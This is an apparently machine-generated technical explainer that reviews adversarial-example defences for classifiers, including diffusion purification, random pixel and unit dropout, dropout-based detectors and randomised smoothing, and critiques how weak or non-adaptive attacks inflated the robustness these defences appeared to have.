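Because a diffusion model denoises in steps, it can produce a realistic output where a one-pass denoiser produces an average. In the earlier example with two clean values, −1 and +1, the best one-pass denoiser for noise of standard deviation 1 turned 0.3 into 0.29, which is not a clean value. An ideal diffusion model starting from 0.3 at that noise level always ends at a clean value, reaching +1 in 65% of runs and −1 in the rest. Its output looks like real data but may not match the original clean value.

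### Add noise, remove it, classify

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, up to a chosen level t\*.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from t\* back to 0.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Neither network trains on adversarial examples, and the classifier stays unchanged.

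Adding noise to an image that may contain an attack helps to cover the attacker's pattern. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as the noise grows. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the theorem does not guarantee that the purified image keeps its original class.

The choice of t\* is a compromise. By the earlier formula for textures, denoising after noise of variance σ² keeps a share v/(v + σ²) of a feature with variance v. On average, the ideal purifier keeps the same share of any change an attacker made to that feature:

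| Noise added (σ) | Faint texture kept (standard deviation 0.02) | Coarse pattern kept (standard deviation 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 14% |

With σ = 0.01, most of an attack on the faint texture survives. With σ = 0.5, the purifier replaces most of the coarse pattern with one it generated. The middle setting removes the attack and keeps the pattern, but it also keeps 80% of a change to the coarse pattern, and an adaptive attacker can search for such changes.

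Lee and Kim (2023) found the same compromise experimentally in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. As they increased the noise on CIFAR-10 images from 30 to 300 steps of a 1,000-step schedule, clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell.

### What DiffPure claimed

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging gradients over 20 random draws (EoT). The table compares it with the best adversarially trained network of the same design in their comparison, leaving out networks that had extra training data:

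| Data, classifier and L-infinity budget | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, 8/255 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4/255 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer, 4/255 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 35.50% |

The robust accuracies for DiffPure come from 512 test images, because attacking it takes so much computation.

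Nie and colleagues found that removing fresh noise from the denoising steps cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggested that randomness makes the defence stronger. But the result could also have raised doubts, because the same drop could occur if randomness merely made the attack's gradients less reliable.

### Why the attack is hard to compute

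An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's loss through every denoising step, which the chain rule makes a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, shrinking by 10% per step would leave less than 0.003% of the gradient, while growing by 10% per step would multiply it almost 14,000-fold. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the poor performance of general-purpose attacks against diffusion purifiers to these vanishing and exploding gradients, along with memory use and randomness.

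The memory problem arises because the usual way of computing a gradient stores the intermediate results of every step. On a graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory, Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps, even for small CIFAR-10 images. Researchers have used several ways around this:

- **The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used, recomputes the intermediate images by solving a second equation instead of storing them. It is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.
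- **Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the real purifier forwards and substitutes something simpler when it computes the gradient. The simplest choice is to pretend that the purifier returned its input unchanged.
- **A surrogate process**, proposed by Lee and Kim, removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that an ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory.

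BPDA can fail in the same way as an oblivious attack. If it ignores the averaging denoiser in the earlier two-pixel example, it makes changes that the denoiser removes completely. The defence then looks perfect, although an attack that follows the true gradient succeeds.

### The same defences under better gradients

Lee and Kim retested several published purifiers on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used PGD with 200 steps, and averaged over 20 random draws for the purifiers with random output. The table gives robust accuracy for the same defence and budget under two ways of getting the gradient:

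| Purifier | Earlier gradient method | Accuracy with it | Accuracy with surrogate or full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Score-based purifier from 2021 | BPDA | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO, which isn't a diffusion model | BPDA | 47.18% | 0.00% |

DiffPure's accuracy fell by 27.5 points although the defence itself had not changed. Unlike most of the earlier autoencoders, it still kept substantial accuracy under an adaptive attack.

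The results for GDMP show how a weak attack can mislead a designer. At each denoising step, GDMP pulls the image back towards the original input to preserve its content. The pull can use squared error or a measure of structural similarity:

| Pull towards the input | Clean accuracy | Under BPDA | Under PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
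| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The last version is by far the least robust of the three, probably because pulling the image towards the input also restores the attack. Under BPDA, however, all three look equally robust, so a designer relying on that test would choose the last one for its clean accuracy.

Lee and Kim then built a stronger purifier. It repeats the cycle of adding and removing noise eight times, starting with little noise and ending with more, and combines the predictions of ten runs. On CIFAR-10 it kept 55.82% accuracy under PGD with EoT, nine points more than DiffPure. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, object that Lee and Kim tested the new defence only with the attack that had defeated DiffPure, without designing a new attack for it. Its accuracy could therefore fall under a new attack, as DiffPure's did.

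### One run or the worst of several

A purifier that adds random noise can give the same image different labels on different runs. Suppose that the clean values are −1 and +1, and that the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A clean +1 returns as −1 in 3.4% of runs. If an attacker first lowers the input to 0.5, this happens in 18% of runs. The table shows what follows for eleven independent runs on the same input:

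| Input | One run is right | All eleven runs are right | A majority vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 1 | 97% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| Attacked, 0.5 | 82% | 11% | 99% |

The single-run column is the right measure when the attacker gets one attempt. If the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one success, the defence is 11% accurate in this example. A defender can vote over several runs, but this takes several times as much computation.

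Voting has done little against attacks that already account for the randomness. Lee and Kim found that combining 40 runs raised the clean accuracy of DiffPure-style purification by up to 8 points but left its robust accuracy about the same. We would expect this if the attack had made the wrong label the most common outcome across runs.

DiffPure's 46.84% accuracy is a mean over five runs, and it doesn't determine worst-of-ten accuracy, the share of images classified correctly on all ten runs. If the same images failed every time, that share would also be 46.84%. If every image instead had an independent 46.84% chance of success on each run, it would be only 0.05%. The true figure must lie between these extremes, so a comparison of two purifiers has to include the number of runs per image.

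### Records and shared weaknesses

NADD, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the content recognisable, it steers the early denoising steps towards a point a random distance from the input, up to a short maximum. The distance also has a minimum, to avoid restoring the attack exactly. The steering has to stop before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on throughout, robust accuracy dropped almost to zero, because the model rebuilt the attack along with the image.

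They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. The evidence for this is thin:

- **Attack.** They give 44.23% as an AutoAttack result. The figures beside it for DiffPure (38.71%) and for Lee and Kim's purifier (42.15%) come from PGD with EoT, which is usually harder on purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD's own accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD with EoT. A drop of just three points on ImageNet would put it behind Lee and Kim's purifier.
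- **Number of images.** The test used 512 images. With so few, the choice of images alone gives a score near 44% a standard error of about 2.2 points, slightly more than the claimed lead.
- **Rivals.** The four adversarially trained networks in the comparison date from 2019 to 2021.

NADD needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute its gradients in full, which is a strength. They leave attacks designed around NADD's steering and extra noise to future work.

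Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, also claim the best results to date, on ImageNet and three smaller data sets. Their purifier uses models that hide patches of an image and reconstruct them from the visible ones. They found that an attack too faint to see can ruin the reconstruction, because the model starts to draw on distant, unrelated patches. AMRM-Pure therefore adjusts the input to undo this effect. One version uses a masked autoencoder and another uses a diffusion model.

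Other recent work is less favourable to purifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked eight purifiers with perturbations computed on another, publicly available diffusion purifier, without using the targets' gradients or outputs. At a budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. Carlini and Wagner had defeated MagNet in a similar way, by attacking autoencoders they trained themselves.

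This result isn't directly comparable with NADD's 44.23%, because NADD was not one of the eight targets and Wang and colleagues counted only images that every system they compared classified correctly before the attack. By a similar count, NADD kept about 58% (44.23/76.23) of its clean accuracy, while the eight purifiers kept an average of about 20%. Three of the eight were a simple blur, a blur with added noise, and JPEG compression, which probably lowered the average. But if the average weights all eight equally, then even if the attack had succeeded every time against those three, its average success rate against the five diffusion purifiers would have been about 69%.

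The attack also had two advantages. The targets used the same classifier as the attacker's copy, and any wrong label counted as success. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label at the same budget, most of the attacks Wang and colleagues tried almost never succeeded.

DiffHammer (2024) and DiffBreak (2025) are two other attacks on diffusion purifiers. DiffBreak limits a measure of how different two images look to people, rather than the largest change to a pixel, so its success rates shouldn't be ranked with results at 4/255.

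Results for another kind of purifier suggest that bad gradients do not explain all of the protection. Räber and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to attack image-compression models, which can fill in plausible detail as diffusion models do but always give the same output for the same input. At 4/255, accuracy with one model, MRIC, was 26.7% when it was set for low realism and 39.0% when it was set for high realism. At 8/255, accuracy was 12.2% and 21.1%. They found no sign of gradient masking and concluded that realistic detail itself makes the attack harder. However, they attacked MRIC only with PGD using the model's own gradients, whereas they tried several specially designed attacks on other models.

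### Compared with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, which approach looks better depends on the attack. Every row in the table uses a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The first row is a 2021 adversarially trained network.

| Defence | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD (with EoT for purifiers) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% | 66.01% | 63.38% |
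| DiffPure | 90.07% | 63.60% | 46.84% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.16% | 70.47% | 55.82% | 55.82% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 71.09% | 59.52% | 59.52% |

Every purifier beats adversarial training under AutoAttack and loses to it under PGD. An attacker can use whichever works better, so the last column is the fairest comparison, and adversarial training leads in it. The purifiers are about three points more accurate on clean images. Lee and Kim also found that the two defences don't combine well. Adding a diffusion purifier to a larger adversarially trained classifier lowered accuracy under PGD from 69.03% to 58.24%. Nie and colleagues had reported an improvement, but they had used AutoAttack.

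Purifiers do better against changes with a limited L2 norm. At a budget of 0.5, the lower of the two scores was 79.45% for DiffPure, 83.59% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 81.03% for NADD, compared with 78.80% for the best adversarially trained network of this design.

The strongest argument for purification concerns attacks that the defender didn't expect. Nie and colleagues tested this with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 and three attacks, including StAdv, which distorts an image by shifting its pixels slightly:

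| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on L-infinity changes | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training on StAdv | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure's figures are probably too high, because they rely on adjoint gradients. If its accuracy under StAdv fell by 27.5 points, as its L-infinity score did in Lee and Kim's test, it would no longer match the network trained on StAdv itself, but it would still be far above the 4.8% of the network trained on L-infinity changes. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure also can't correct changes in colour.

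Purification costs more with every prediction, whereas adversarial training is expensive only once. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes that a diffusion model's running time grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Nguyen and colleagues measured the time per ImageNet image on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres:

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Seconds per image |
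|---|---|---|
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight cycles | 620 | 46.98 |

At these speeds, purifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images one after another would take 15 hours with NADD and 27 days with Lee and Kim's purifier. An attack takes far more computation, since 20 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step require 400 gradient calculations per image. NADD is fast enough to check occasional uploads but too slow for video. An adversarially trained classifier needs only one ordinary forward pass per image.

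### A test on radio signals

Purification is not limited to images. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, applied it to a classifier that recognises 24 ways of encoding information in a radio wave. Their denoiser trains on mixtures of clean signals and Gaussian noise, much like a diffusion model. At prediction time they add no noise. They give the denoiser the received signal and a setting between 0 and 1 that tells it how clean to assume the signal is:

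| Assumed cleanness | Accuracy on clean signals | Accuracy under PGD, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.69% | 38.97% |
| 0.80 | 53.50% | 44.97% |
| 0.85 (chosen) | 70.00% | 42.30% |
| 0.90 | 80.39% | 37.89% |

The compromise is the same as with images, but here it is severe. Even at the chosen setting, the system misclassifies 30% of clean signals.

Liu and colleagues report that their method beats adversarial training under PGD by at least 20.58% in relative terms. Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training.

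The attacker in this study is oblivious. Liu and colleagues define the attack on the signal classifier alone and describe no attack that passes through the denoiser. If they attacked the adversarially trained classifier through its own gradients, as is usual, they tested it harder than the denoiser. Their denoiser is easier to attack than DiffPure because it does not use a long chain of steps or add random noise, so an adaptive test would have taken little compute.

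## Does dropping pixels or units at prediction time stop an attacker?

Input dropout normally stops when training ends, so the classifier is a fixed function and an attacker can compute its gradient. Some defences keep dropping random pixels or hidden units at prediction time, so the attacker can't know which ones the next prediction will use. This defeats an attack that ignores the randomness, but most of the protection disappears when the attacker averages over many random masks.

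### A mask the attacker can't see

Suppose the toy classifier drops each pixel with 50% probability at prediction time and doubles the values of the rest. Of the 16 equally likely masks, 10 give the clean image (0.8, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3) the right label, so a single prediction is right only 62.5% of the time. A majority vote over many predictions is almost always right.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.15 computes the gradient under one random mask that drops the top-left and bottom-right pixels. The gradient is zero there, so the attacker changes only the other two pixels. If the attacker instead averages the gradient over many masks, the average is non-zero at every pixel and has the same sign as in the undefended classifier.

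| Image | Average score over all masks | Masks that give the right label |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | 10 of 16 |
| Attacked with one mask's gradient | 0.4 | 9 of 16 |
| Attacked with the averaged gradient | −0.2 | 7 of 16 |

The averaged attack lowers the average score by 0.9, as much as FGSM did when the classifier had no masks, and the majority vote is now wrong.

Averaging works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

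∇ₓ E[ L(f(m · x), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(m · x), y) ]

Here E is the average over masks m. The attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing n masks independently and averaging over them, and only needs to know how the defender draws masks. The random error is proportional to 1/√n, so 100 masks give a tenth of the error of one. This method is called expectation over transformation (EoT), and researchers also use it against diffusion purifiers.

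Voting over random draws makes predictions more reliable, but it also gives the attacker a steadier target. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a classifier averaged over all its random draws is deterministic.

An attacker can sample masks instead of trying every one. Xie and colleagues, whose 2018 defence resizes and pads each image at random, had called an attack over a larger set of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner report in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that sampling reduced that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

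### Dropping 90% of the pixels

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, trained and tested classifiers on images with most of their values missing. They reasoned that neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other, so a scattered sample keeps most of the useful information. They dropped the red, green and blue values separately and didn't rescale the remaining values. Because their colour values ran from −1 to 1, a dropped value became mid-grey rather than black.

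The table gives accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-110 is a deeper version of a ResNet-20.

| Network | Values dropped in training | Values dropped in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | none | none | 93.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 90% | 75.2% |
| ResNet-110 | 90% | 90% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-110 | a random rate from 0 to 100% for each image | 90% | 83.0% |

On German traffic signs, dropping 90% of the values lowered accuracy by only about 4 points. Training with varied drop rates also lets the user trade accuracy for robustness by changing the rate, without retraining.

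Hosseini and colleagues attacked the networks with PGD, averaging the gradient over 10 random masks at each step. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change 3% of the pixels (L0), make a change with an L2 norm of up to 1, or change every value by up to 16/255 (L-infinity). If the last two budgets use the same −1 to 1 scale as the images, they equal 0.5 and 8/255 on the usual 0 to 1 scale, which are common budgets for CIFAR-10. The L2 and L-infinity budgets for traffic signs were twice as large.

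Against L0 attacks, Hosseini and colleagues also rejected inputs when the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, exceeded a threshold. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. They set the threshold so that rejection lowered accuracy on clean images by one percentage point. The strongest version averaged the probabilities over 10 masks before applying the threshold.

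Higher drop rates made the networks more robust under all three budgets. Against L0 attacks at high drop rates, the version with averaging and rejection was about as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Hosseini and colleagues show the robustness results only as charts and call the work preliminary. They describe no attack that tries to keep the entropy low while changing the label, so the rejection rule is untested against attackers who account for it.

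### Are ten masks enough?

At a drop rate of 90%, one mask gives the attacker a gradient for only a tenth of the input values. With 10 masks, about 35% of the values (0.9¹⁰) are dropped by every mask and so have no gradient at that step. With 40 masks, the share falls to about 1.5%.

Later steps use new masks and fill in some of the gaps. On CIFAR-10, each step could change a value by at most 2/255, so reaching the L-infinity limit takes at least eight steps, or about twelve for a value that has a gradient only 65% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues don't state how many steps they used. In a deep network, the gradient at one pixel also depends on which other pixels are kept, so an average over a few masks can have the wrong sign.

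*Stochastic Security* gives 10 to 30 as the usual number of samples in such tests, and argues that a fair test needs enough of them to closely approximate the averaged classifier. One way to check is to raise the number of masks until accuracy stops falling. Hosseini and colleagues report results for only one setting, 10 masks, so their test doesn't show that 10 were enough.

There appears to be no independent test of their networks, but Tramèr and colleagues tested a close relative called ME-Net. ME-Net drops a large share of the pixels at random, estimates the missing ones from the rest, and classifies the result. Its designers had run several attacks from multiple starting points, but without averaging the gradient over masks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

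| ME-Net version | One mask per step | 40 masks per step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 35% | 15% |
| With adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Averaging removed more than half of the first version's apparent robustness. The second version was less robust than the same kind of network adversarially trained without ME-Net, which reaches over 40% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used to train the second version was too weak.

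The test is more relevant to Hosseini and colleagues' method than ME-Net's design suggests. On CIFAR-10, the output of ME-Net's reconstruction step was almost identical to the masked image, so the classifier was effectively working on masked images, much as in the 2019 study.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked the ME-Net classifier by itself, with no pixels dropped, and couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. An ordinary network falls to about zero under such an attack. Training on masked images therefore made the weights somewhat more robust, and hiding the mask at prediction time added at most about five points of accuracy.

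### Dropping hidden units

Other defences drop hidden units instead of pixels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, applied dropout at prediction time in one layer near the output. Their algorithm raises that drop rate until accuracy on clean images has fallen by as much as the user will accept.

The test used Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which succeeded only if the model predicted the wrong label the attacker had chosen. On MNIST, a drop rate of 50% cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 13.89% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, a drop rate of 70% cut the attack's success rate to 43.33%, with a clean accuracy of 77%.

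Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and the drop rates, but the attack they describe takes its gradients from randomly sampled networks without averaging them at each step. They attribute the defence's success to the high variance of these gradients, which averaging reduces.

Their own figures suggest that the attack missed adversarial examples, as it did in Li and colleagues' MNIST test. An attack with no limit on the change can turn one digit into another. The defended network labels about 98.6% of ordinary digits correctly, so it should read the altered image as the new digit, and a competent attack should succeed, about that often. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list the failure of unlimited attacks as a warning sign of gradient masking. The 79% accuracy that Goel reported for dropout at prediction time is no stronger evidence, because that attack appears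 not to have taken the defence into account.

Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues introduced in 2018, draws units at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to the size of their outputs, and sets the output of any unit it never draws to zero. In a layer with outputs of 3 and 1, two draws keep the larger unit 94% of the time and the smaller one 44% of the time. The method then divides each surviving output by its chance of survival, which leaves each unit's average output unchanged.

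Dhillon and colleagues tested this defence only with single-step attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner averaged the gradient over 10 random draws at every step of their attack and fixed a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at an L-infinity budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. At the larger budget, accuracy was still below 10% when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times it was tested.

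Wang and colleagues had also attacked activation pruning on CIFAR-10 and succeeded only 77.78% of the time. The two tests used different networks and limited the change to the input in different ways, but the gap is another reason to doubt the 43.33% figure for defensive dropout.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that averaging at each step was often unnecessary. They repeated several earlier attacks with one random draw per step, in some cases with a different step size or number of steps:

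| Defence | Draws per step in the earlier attack | Success | Success with one draw per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' random image transformations | 30 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The defence makes a new random draw at each step of an attack, so much of the randomness cancels out over hundreds of small steps. Averaging over several draws at each step matters more when the defence is more random. Against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, attacks with 100 steps and 10 draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Dropping most of the pixels is also highly random, which may be why averaging made such a difference against ME-Net.

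### Consistent answers leave little to hide

A random mask can confuse an attacker only if the network's output depends on the mask. But a user wants the same answer every time, so the defender trains the network on masked images until the mask makes little difference. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance and prove in a simple setting that randomness provides less protection as invariance grows.

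In their setting, each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier outputs the number's sign, and the attacker can shift the number by up to ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining teaches the classifier to subtract the mean of 1, and a majority vote then removes the remaining randomness. For ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give:

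| System | Clean accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same with a majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the random shift appears to help until retraining and voting remove the gain. The last column counts all inputs, including those the system misclassified before the attack, and the random shift never helps there. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness to the errors that the defence introduces.

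They found the same conflict on a ten-class set of ImageNet photographs. One defence applied up to six random transformations to each image and took a majority vote over 500 predictions. Training the network further on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. The pattern was the same but weaker with Gaussian noise.

Gao and colleagues didn't test input dropout, and their argument covers only part of what it does. If a network gives an attacked image the same wrong label under nearly every mask, keeping the mask secret doesn't help. But masks also delete parts of the attack. If an attacker changes five input values and the drop rate is 90%, a mask removes all five 59% of the time, and the result is identical to the clean image under the same mask. So if the network labels the clean image correctly under nearly every mask,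 a majority vote over masks will give the correct label, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Provable guarantees from random deletion build on this argument.

Invariance on clean images helps this kind of protection, but the protection works only against changes to a few values. The L0 budget that Hosseini and colleagues used allows changes to about 92 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and a mask has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of removing all of them. An L-infinity attack can change every value, so any mask that leaves part of the image also leaves some of the change.

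Randomness also helps an attacker who can resubmit the same image until one prediction is wrong, as it does with diffusion purifiers. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that defences are often just as robust without their randomness, and recommends testing a deterministic version of any random defence. For input dropout, this could mean averaging over a fixed set of masks, so that every resubmission would get the same answer and anyone testing the defence could compute the exact gradient.

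Averaging over the randomness also weakened a newer defence, the noise and filter that Stalder, Grewe and colleagues tested in 2026.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Dropout can also flag suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly. Feinman and colleagues proposed this for images in 2017. The detector runs the same input through the network several times with different units dropped and measures how much the outputs disagree:

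U(x) = average of ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²

Here yᵢ is the list of class probabilities from run i, and ȳ is the mean over all runs. Suppose each run splits its probability between the same two classes. If three runs on a clean image give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the disagreement is 0.013. If three runs on an attacked image give one class 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, the disagreement is 0.173. The detector rejects any input whose disagreement is above a threshold.

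An attacker can lower the disagreement between runs by looking for a change that produces the same wrong label in all of them. Following the averaged gradient helps find such a change. In another 2017 study, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, including one based on dropout uncertainty.

Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin (2020), in *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*, adapted the idea to speech recognition. Their attacks altered recordings so that Mozilla's DeepSpeech system would transcribe them as "okay google unlock phone and delete files". They ran each recording through the network 50 times and measured the distance from each transcription to the most central one. Because transcriptions can differ in length, they used edit distance, the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements needed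 to turn one text into the other. A second classifier used the pattern of distances to decide whether the recording was an attack.

The detector was right 96.5% of the time on a mix of original recordings and ordinary attacks. Its accuracy fell to 88.5% against an attack that also trained with dropout switched on, even though the detector had trained on examples of this stronger attack.

The test gives better evidence than one with only oblivious attacks, but the attack trained with only 5% of the units dropped, while the defence dropped 10%. Jayashankar and colleagues chose the lower rate because their attack almost never produced the target sentence at 10%. They don't describe averaging over several dropout draws at each step, which might have made the attack work at the higher rate. The attack also didn't directly optimise for agreement between the transcriptions.

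A detector with 88.5% accuracy would also raise many false alarms where attacks are rare. If it is wrong equally often on original and altered recordings, and one recording in 1,000 is an attack, it would wrongly flag about 115 original recordings for every attack.

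## Can adding noise or deleting pixels at random give a provable guarantee?

Adding noise or deleting pixels at random can give a provable guarantee, but only against small changes, and each prediction takes many passes through the network. The method, called randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the random perturbation is large compared with the attacker's change, copies of the attacked image are statistically similar to copies of the clean one. The attacker can then shift the vote by only a limited amount and can't overturn a lead larger than that.

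The certified radius of an image is the size of change up to which the system provably gives it the same label. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. It is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within that radius, unlike accuracy measured under one attack.

### How far Gaussian noise protects a vote

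Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which outputs the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image. Lecuyer and colleagues proved a first guarantee for such classifiers with tools from differential privacy, a theory of data protection. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the largest radius around the image within which g's label is guaranteed not to change, given only how often f outputs each label under the noise.

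Suppose there are two classes, and f gives the top label to a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r. The proof uses p and assumes nothing else about f, so it looks for the worst case: of all classifiers with this p, which one loses the most votes? The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change. After the attack, its top label still has a share of

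Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Every other classifier keeps at least this share. The label can't change while the share is above one half, which gives the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attack of length 0.2 leaves the top label with at least 81% of the vote, and an attack of length 0.4 leaves it with at least 68%. With more than two classes, the radius also depends on the share of the runner-up, p₂:

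R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

This is the formula that Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. It is exact for the base classifier only when the boundary is flat, but it gives a guarantee for the vote whatever the boundary's shape. The toy classifier is linear, so its certified radius equals its true distance to the boundary, 0.22. The chosen change of ±0.15 at each of the four pixels has an L2 length of 0.30, so it lies outside the certified radius, and it flips the label.

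Adding more noise increases the certified radius only if the classifier still recognises the image. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of Gaussian noise that they used for voting. They also point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because each object covers more pixels and its shape remains visible.

### From votes to a stated confidence

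Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and put it into the formula for R. If the bound isn't above one half, give no certificate.

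The second sample has to be new, because a label picked for its lead in one sample will tend to look stronger in that sample than it is. The table shows how the number of copies affects the radius when σ = 0.5 and exactly 90% of the copies agree:

| Copies classified | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

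Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above about 0.95, so large radii require strong noise.

Predicting a label takes fewer copies than certifying a radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one image and 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 copies. The system abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the radius can still bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain often.

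### What the denoiser adds

An ordinary classifier works poorly as the base classifier because it wasn't trained on heavily noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser in front of it. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the majority vote follows as before. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier combined.

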